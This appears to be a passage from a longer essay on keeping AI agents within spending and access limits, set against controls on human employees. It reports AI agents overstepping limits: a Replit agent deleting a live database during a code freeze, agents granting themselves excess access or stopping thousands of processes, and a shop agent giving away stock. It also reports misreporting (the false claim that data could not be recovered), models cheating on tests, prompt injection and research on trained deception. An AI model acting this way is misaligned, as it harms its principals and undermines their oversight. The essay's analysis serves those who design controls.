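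Later results look better but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in these scenarios but often remarked that it was being tested. A low rate of misbehavior can come from better conduct, from recognizing a test or from training on published descriptions of the scenario. Researchers can vary the story and check whether the rate stays low, which a real company cannot do because each employee faces a crisis once. But a model that recognizes the general pattern may also recognize the variations.

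### Can a second model check the first?

A reviewer that shares the first agent's blind spots adds little, as the calculation for the Revlon payment showed. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed 33% of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

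The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the probability that a second model misses an error the first has missed. Still, it means agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. A department that pays an invoice whenever two models report the same total would let many shared errors through.

Models also overrate their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognize their own summaries and tended to rate them above summaries by others, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI judges also favor other models whose mistakes resemble their own.

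A model may overlook an error that it can correct. Ken Tsui tested 14 models in 2025 by placing the same mistakes either in the model's own answer or in a message from the user. The models corrected far fewer of the mistakes that appeared to be their own, but adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. These models had not been trained to reason at length before answering, and newer models that are trained this way are probably better at noticing their own errors. A department could still easily present work to a reviewing model as someone else's.

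Ozer and Nti used AI judges themselves, which provides some evidence about how recent models perform in that role. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on which option the model had chosen in all 701 dilemma answers that both reviewed, and a human reviewer of 141 of these answers agreed too. Agreement was lower on matters of interpretation, such as whether an answer blamed the person who set the rule. When the researchers later used judges to review the cheating agents' reasoning, Claude's provider blocked most of the requests, and they had to switch to a model from xAI. An automatic approver can fail in the same way, so a payment system needs to hold a payment when the reviewer does not answer.

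None of these studies measured how often two models approve the same bad invoice. A department could measure this by mixing false invoices into the agents' work without releasing any money. Suppose it plants 200, and the first model misses 20 and the second misses 30. If the misses were independent, about 3 would get past both models. If 12 actually do, the second model catches only 8 of the 20 that the first missed, or 40%, although it catches 85% of all the false invoices. The department should base its spending limit on the 40%.

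## Spending limits and approvals for AI agents in use

By late 2026, consumers were letting AI agents spend their money, and companies were letting agents change live software. Payment companies have designed limits for agents that work much like the limit on a clerk's purchase card. Limits on software work are usually looser, and some of the best-known accidents have happened in that work.

### How a capped payment works

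The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, is now developing it further. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. Any change to a mandate invalidates the signature, so an agent cannot raise its own spending limit without detection.

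AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Under the technical specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase could go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the conditions and repeats them back to the user. Here they are one pair of shoes from a named shop, for less than $100, by Friday.
2. The user approves the conditions on a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved, and confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandate includes the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use it.
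3. The price falls to $95. The shop sends a signed offer with the item and the price, and the agent signs a final mandate for exactly that offer.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the final mandate against the user's conditions. If they match, it releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the offer is the one it made and that it meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential covers this purchase and takes the payment.
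6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the shoes cost $105, the credential provider refuses the payment, whatever reasons the agent gives. The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires all these checks to run in ordinary code. Besides the amount, a payment mandate can restrict who receives the money and when. AP2 also provides a total budget for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly.

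The payment credential can be a token that works only once, so a copy stolen after the purchase would be useless. For purchases in ChatGPT, PayPal describes a token of this kind that only one merchant can use, with limits on amount and time.

An agent might try to get around the cap by using one $100 mandate at two shops, much as Joe split his widget order. The specification forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule relies on the agent to obey it, so a credential provider would do well to keep its own record of used mandates. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles. A company that runs the agent, controls the approval screen and supplies the payment credential would be checking its own agent's purchases, so duties would not be properly segregated.

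*Agent Governance Protocol*, which the banking industry body BIAN promotes as an alternative to AP2, criticizes AP2 for requiring someone to update every payment processor by hand to cut off a compromised agent. A short expiry limits the damage, and AP2 recommends the shortest that still lets the agent finish its task. BIAN also complains that AP2 leaves no evidence for disputes, but this seems outdated now that AP2 version 0.2 has signed mandates and receipts.

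### Asking before paying

A spending cap blocks any payment above a set amount, while an approval threshold requires a person to approve payments above a lower amount. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced a plan to let users set both, along with restrictions on merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. With a threshold of $50 and a cap of $200, an agent could buy $30 headphones by itself, would need approval for a $120 pair, and could not buy a $250 pair.

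Under a proposal published in Fortune (2026), the retailer would check the user's signed rule at checkout, and a bank transfer could trigger a fresh confirmation. A ban on buying would then hold even if the agent had wider access to the user's account.

OpenAI's first payment product for agents is stricter than the June plan. It works with Dots, the always-on assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can write "Custom Rules" for what a dot may do, and a separate check reviews its actions before it takes them.

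In November OpenAI added a wallet to ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card's details.

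Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that when OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, US users on that plan also got the wallet, and purchases still needed their approval. The approval threshold is therefore effectively $0. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Sellers can still refuse to deal with the agent. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets.

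### A shop that gave things away

An agent can lose money without overspending. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Simon Willison's blog post about the trial, also titled *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's written limits: it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was not to order much more than the shop could stock, about 30 of each product.

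Neither limit covered prices, so the agent could lose money on every sale without breaching either one. Employees persuaded it to give discounts and to sell tungsten cubes below cost. A minimum price in the sales software would have prevented many of these losses.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for tracking customers and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive and required its approval for generous treatment of customers. This agent approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude models, so they may have shared the tendency to please people that made the first one a poor shopkeeper.

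Requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped more. The Decoder attributes the profits to better software and "more bureaucracy". The models, tools and procedures all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The improved shop was still easy to manipulate. In late 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents about a board decision. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Like the Barings auditors, the agents accepted forged papers that a call to the supposed source would have exposed.

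### A deleted database and Amazon's outages

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds applications from written descriptions. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and said the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

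The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had enough access to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, adding a technical restriction where there had been only an instruction. The agent's false statement about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it, so a principal should test independently whether an action is reversible.

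Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that engineers had let the agent make changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the interruption affected a single tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its two regions in mainland China. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Afterwards it introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

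In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on a series of outages in Amazon's shopping business. An internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

Both accounts of the December interruption are compatible with a failure of least privilege. Amazon is right that an employee with the same access could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to restrict that access whoever uses it. But this doesn't show whether AI tools make such mistakes more likely. To find out, Amazon would have to compare outages per thousand changes made with and without the tools.

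### When approval becomes a habit

Peer review works only if reviewers read what they approve. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%, as Anthropic reported when it made an automatic check the default.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. People may take more care over a plan because it comes up rarely and is easier to understand than a single command. The wallet's approval screen is like a plan in this respect, at least while people use it only a few times a week.

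Better evidence comes from the experiment in which long sessions made paid testers less vigilant. Each of the 1,053 testers received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. They rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
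|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester reviewing the 116 commands that the automatic check let through would have stopped 6 of them, or about 5%. That is less than half the testers' average rate, so people tended to miss the same commands as the software. The numbers are small, but they suggest that adding human approval after an automatic check helps even less than the testers' low average implies.

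The testers worked on an artificial project, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have clicked faster than people do at work. Anthropic also sells the product and was justifying a change to it. But even if the testers had stopped three times as many dangerous commands, they would have let through more than half.

### What replaced the prompts

The automatic check uses a second AI model as the approver. Actions that only read data go ahead without its approval, as do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to reverse. A fast filter screens riskier actions, and the model then reasons at length about those the filter flags.

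This second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In tests described by Anthropic, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from just 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the checker to a bad decision, and the checker performed better without them. Société Générale's control staff would likewise have caught Kerviel sooner if they had ignored his explanations.

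When the check fails, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user may ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the check treats this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

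Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could make coding agents harm their users. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 19% succeeded when the agent had full access and about 6% when an automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The newest Claude models also resisted more than 99.9% of attacks without the check, so most of their advantage comes from the models themselves.

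Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results if people save their attention for a few important decisions. The check also blocks certain actions outright, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, and organizations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants to take a blocked action has to run it personally or switch the check off.

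### Incidents the developers disclosed

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior and has described several cases, some of which the automatic check stopped.

| What the employee asked for or the agent was doing | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old versions of a project | Deleted shared copies | Deletion went ahead |
| Save a report to an internal drive | Tried to publish it on a public site after the upload failed | Check blocked it and asked the user |
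| Set up read-only access to billing | Chose a role with full administrative control | Check blocked it |
| A long-running task | Tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units | Check blocked it before training jobs on hundreds of chips were lost |

Anthropic describes such agents as "overeager" because they try to help but go beyond what the user would approve. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted money or feared anything. In the billing case, the employee stated the limit clearly, and the agent could still pick a role that exceeded it. An agent that sets up access therefore needs a cap on the access it can grant, just as a purchasing agent needs a cap on what it can spend.

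Like the inquiries into rogue traders, these cases don't show how often limits fail, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Counting blocked actions doesn't show this either, because some blocks may be mistaken. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). Depending on how long the sessions are, most of Gusto's blocks could be errors.

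In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor found no cases in its most severe category, though agents did sometimes work around a restriction to finish a task. By the 3/n rule, finding no severe cases in 10 million sessions would put their rate below about one in 3 million. This estimate holds only if the monitor would have recognized every severe case, and it applies only to OpenAI's staff and the models they used at the time.

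There is less public evidence from outside the AI companies. Lemkin published his own experience, and the public learned of Amazon's outages from leaks. A company whose agent overpays a supplier has little reason to announce it, so failure rates are mostly unknown.

### How many companies have working controls?

Surveys suggest that most companies adopted AI agents before they had controls for them, but most of these surveys come from companies that sell such controls. SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 technology professionals. Eighty percent said their companies' AI agents had taken unintended actions, and 44% said their companies had policies to secure the agents. Okta, which sells login and identity services, surveyed 260 executives the same year. Ninety-one percent said their organizations used AI agents, but only 10% said they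 had a well-developed strategy for managing the accounts of software and other nonhuman users.

Gravitee, which sells tools for managing agents and the connections between programs, reported in early 2026 that about 14% of organizations had full security approval for every agent they put into use. All three sellers benefit if customers think they are badly prepared. The survey results also depend on what each respondent counts as an agent, and on what counts as an "unintended action", which might be a deleted database or a clumsy email.

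Having written policies and approvals also does not mean that the controls work. Lemkin had a clear policy, and his agent deleted the database anyway. A more useful survey would count how many orders went through when each company told an agent to place a harmless test order above the agent's limit.

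## Are AI agents easier to keep within limits than employees?

A company can test an AI agent a thousand times by telling it to place a forbidden order and erasing its memory after each attempt. The same test would work about once on a clerk, who would remember it. Several writers have argued that differences like this should make AI agents easier to control than people.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* makes the boldest case that AI is easier to control than people. It argues that employers, schools and parents can influence people only through rewards, punishments and example, while an AI developer can read every number inside a model and calculate which changes would produce the desired behavior. The essay puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) is much more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope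 & Belrose*.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI is controllable, but they rely less on access to a model's internals. They think the debate focuses too much on the extremes of trusting a model's training and having a person approve every action. The methods in between include fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

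In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AI. Copies of one model could fill thousands of jobs, and Patel expects no principal-agent problem among them, because every copy would work for the company's profit. Patel is only 25% sure that such companies will work roughly this way.

These writers mean different things by control. A principal may find it easier to restrict an agent (take options away from it), to observe it (find out what it did and why), or to motivate it (get it to pursue the right goal). Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss restricting and observing, Patel discusses motivating, and Belrose and Pope discuss observing and motivating.

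The advantages Belrose and Pope describe belong mainly to the developer, who has the model's weights. A department that rents the model can log what its own agent does but usually cannot inspect or retrain the model.

### What an employer can do with software

Developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, and Kolt writes that agents' actions are arguably more transparent than people's on some level. But reading the log is harder than keeping it. If an agent places 1,000 orders a day and each order takes 20 steps, the log gains 20,000 entries a day, and a person would need almost 56 hours to read them at ten seconds each. Checking a random 2% of the orders takes just over an hour. That check has an 88% chance of catching a fault that affects one order in ten, but only a 2% chance of catching one that affects one order in a thousand. A second AI model can read the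 whole log, but it will catch the fault only if it recognizes it.

An AI agent also has no personal expenses, so it lacks the usual reasons for stealing from an employer, though it may still overspend to finish a task. Patel imagines a company that still has a conflict of interest, and expects an "intensified" principal-agent problem between its AI managers, who know everything about the company, and its shareholders, who know roughly nothing.

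Belrose and Pope argue that training would remove secret aims as well. They say gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, would dismantle the circuits behind a secret plot and reuse them for something that raises the score. Byrnes objects that people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose replied by asking why anyone would expect the brain to overwrite all such desires. Even if gradient descent works this way, it removes only aims that hold down the model's score in training. The o3 experiments suggest that training can strengthen an aim that raises the score, such as pleasing the grader.

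A department can cancel an agent's access or block a clerk's card within seconds. The main difference is what happens next. A clerk can appeal, sue or take what they know to a competitor. An agent can do none of this, but it may have started other agents, which the department also has to stop. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has paid only half the staff. A fail-safe could let the agent finish the payroll but start nothing new.

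Testing is probably the most distinctive advantage. When a department tests an AI model, it learns about every copy it will use, whereas testing a job applicant covers only one person. Belrose and Pope add that developers can reset the model's memory between tests so that it cannot adapt to the tests. Researchers can also deliberately build an untrustworthy agent to see whether a safeguard works. Kolt cites a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive and found that the deception persisted through safety training.

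Byrnes doubts that test results would apply to an AI system that keeps learning at work, because even reading a newspaper would make it slightly different from the system the developer tested. Belrose replied that developers can test for this by letting the system learn in different settings and seeing how it changes. Today's language models do not change their weights while they work, so Byrnes's objection mostly concerns future systems. An agent that keeps notes between tasks also changes, but a developer can read or delete the notes.

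Tests can also miss important conditions of real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is known too late for a useful prediction. In another of their examples, the developers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect long conversations, and the chatbot misbehaved in them. A department could just as easily forget to test what its purchasing agent does when a supplier goes bankrupt.

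Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a reviewer can read something like their thoughts. Kolt warns that this text may not reflect what determines the model's actions, and that it can run to thousands of words per action. The written reasoning is still useful, since the models that cheated on faulty programming tests nearly always mentioned the conflict in it. But developers may give up this advantage to save time. Patel expects AI workers to exchange internal numerical representations directly, because these carry more information than words.

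The developer would still have the weights, but *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that a huge gap separates having the weights from understanding what happens inside the model, and that research is closing it slowly. Byrnes gives the example of a model that reliably answers "apple" to some prompt. Explaining why it doesn't answer "banana" might take decades, whereas an aircraft designer could probably soon explain why a plane pitches to the left. Belrose and Pope's argument does not strictly require such an explanation, because gradient descent can change a model's behavior without anyone understanding the result. However, a department would need one to learn why its agent chose an expensive supplier.

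Finally, a department can restrict an AI agent in ways that might lead an employee to refuse the job or complain to a union, such as allowing access to one supplier for ten minutes and recording every keystroke. AI agents' lack of rights may not last, since Byrnes expects more people to find it unethical to build only subservient AI.

Organizations may also choose not to use such tight limits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that letting AI systems complete larger tasks on their own will be an "ever-present temptation", but they expect errors to deter companies. Their best example is driverless cars, where Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its license, while the more cautious Waymo became the market leader. Evidence from coding agents suggests the opposite, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. One reason may be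 that overly broad access to files can go unnoticed for years, whereas a company can lose its license after a crash.

### Where employees are easier to control

The most serious disadvantage of AI agents is that strangers can give them orders. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*). For example, an invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. A clerk would find this sentence odd, but an AI agent may obey it because the model receives the invoice and its principal's instructions as one stream of text.

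Users can trick a model into breaking its developer's rules. Belrose and Pope do not count this as evidence that AI is hard to control, because the users are controlling it. Their argument does not help a department, which needs to control its agent and prevent strangers from controlling it.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in a review of 100 agents in commercial use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document. By contrast, OpenAI scores its GPT-6 Sol model at 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If this means that each attack has an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker needs about 24 attempts for an even chance that one succeeds. Anthropic's newest models did better still in tests that Anthropic commissioned. These results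 come from different attacks on different systems, so they don't show how much safer one agent is than another.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. It also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Criminals are developing their own injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

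Fraudsters deceive clerks too, and a fair comparison would send the same false invoices to clerks and agents. But the ability to test identical copies of an agent also helps attackers, because anyone with access to the same model can try attacks in private until one works. They can't do this with a clerk. A department can limit the damage by not letting an agent that reads strangers' invoices change bank details.

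An agent works faster than an employee, so an error can do more damage before anyone stops it. If a clerk places 20 bad orders a day and the department takes five days to notice and block the card, it has 100 bad orders to deal with. If an agent places 1,000 a day around the clock, the department has to stop it within 2.4 hours to keep the total to 100. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the new circuit breakers that stock markets introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A cap on orders per hour would work similarly for a purchasing agent, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

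Copies of an agent also share its faults. Suppose a false invoice has a 1% chance of deceiving each clerk, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of deceiving an AI model whose copies all respond alike. With equal numbers of clerks and copies, the average number deceived is the same, but there is a 1% chance that the invoice deceives every copy.

| | 100 clerks | 100 copies of one AI agent |
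|---|---|---|
| Average number deceived | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is deceived | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all are deceived | Practically zero | 1% |

On the other hand, a developer who fixes the fault fixes it everywhere, while an employer would have to retrain 100 clerks one by one.

Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI executive, and expects almost no miscommunication among them. The copies would all share the executive's misjudgments. Good communication also makes collusion easier, so requiring a second copy's approval would add little protection if the copies pursued something other than the company's profit.

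An employer also cannot count on fines or dismissal to deter an AI agent. An agent that expects no punishment has one less reason to hide a mistake, but this benefit may be small, because most of the models that cheated on programming tests usually did not explain the conflict.

The last disadvantage is the agent's technical skill. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test shows what these models can do when told to attack, not how often an agent would attack its employer's controls. Still, few clerks could break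 into the system that stores their spending limit, and a department that gives such a model a job can't assume that the model lacks the skill to do so.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. An agent might instead try to persuade a person to approve something. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. Even if they are right, this offers little protection here, because an approver who signs for a $7,200 payment is spending the department's money rather than their own.

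### Restricting, observing and motivating

The clearest advantage of AI agents over employees is that a principal can restrict them more easily. A department can set a new limit for every task an agent does, and the agent cannot resign over it. There is no count of how often agents and employees get past the same limit while doing the same work. The advantage will probably shrink as models become more capable, especially where the agent can edit the limit or influence the person who enforces it. It should last longer where a separate organization enforces the limit, such as a bank to which the agent can only submit payments.

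AI agents are also easier to observe in principle, because they leave better records and allow repeated tests, but people may not notice what the records contain. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A department could plant the same 50 improper orders in an agent's log and in a clerk's paperwork, and see which ones its reviewers find. More capable models could make observation easier by reading other agents' logs, or harder by recognizing tests and reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

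Employees compare best with AI agents on motivation, at least from an ordinary employer's point of view. An employer can offer a clerk a raise, and many clerks also have scruples. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused dishonest instructions far more often than AI models did, though researchers would have to repeat the comparison to see whether this holds for current models.

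A developer has more influence over an AI agent than an employer has over an employee, because the developer can train the model. Some recent Claude models followed the written specification when other models cheated, so good conduct under pressure is possible. There is little evidence yet on whether such conduct lasts when an agent has far more to gain by breaking a rule than it had in training. More capable agents should be better at understanding what their principals want, but also at working out what behavior their training rewards.

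Byrnes thinks Belrose and Pope should disavow their essay if developers train the most powerful future AI in a meaningfully different way from today's language models. Belrose denies that the essay's argument depends on language models, and says it holds as long as developers can adjust a system's internal workings directly. A department that rents its agent cannot make such adjustments, even to today's models.
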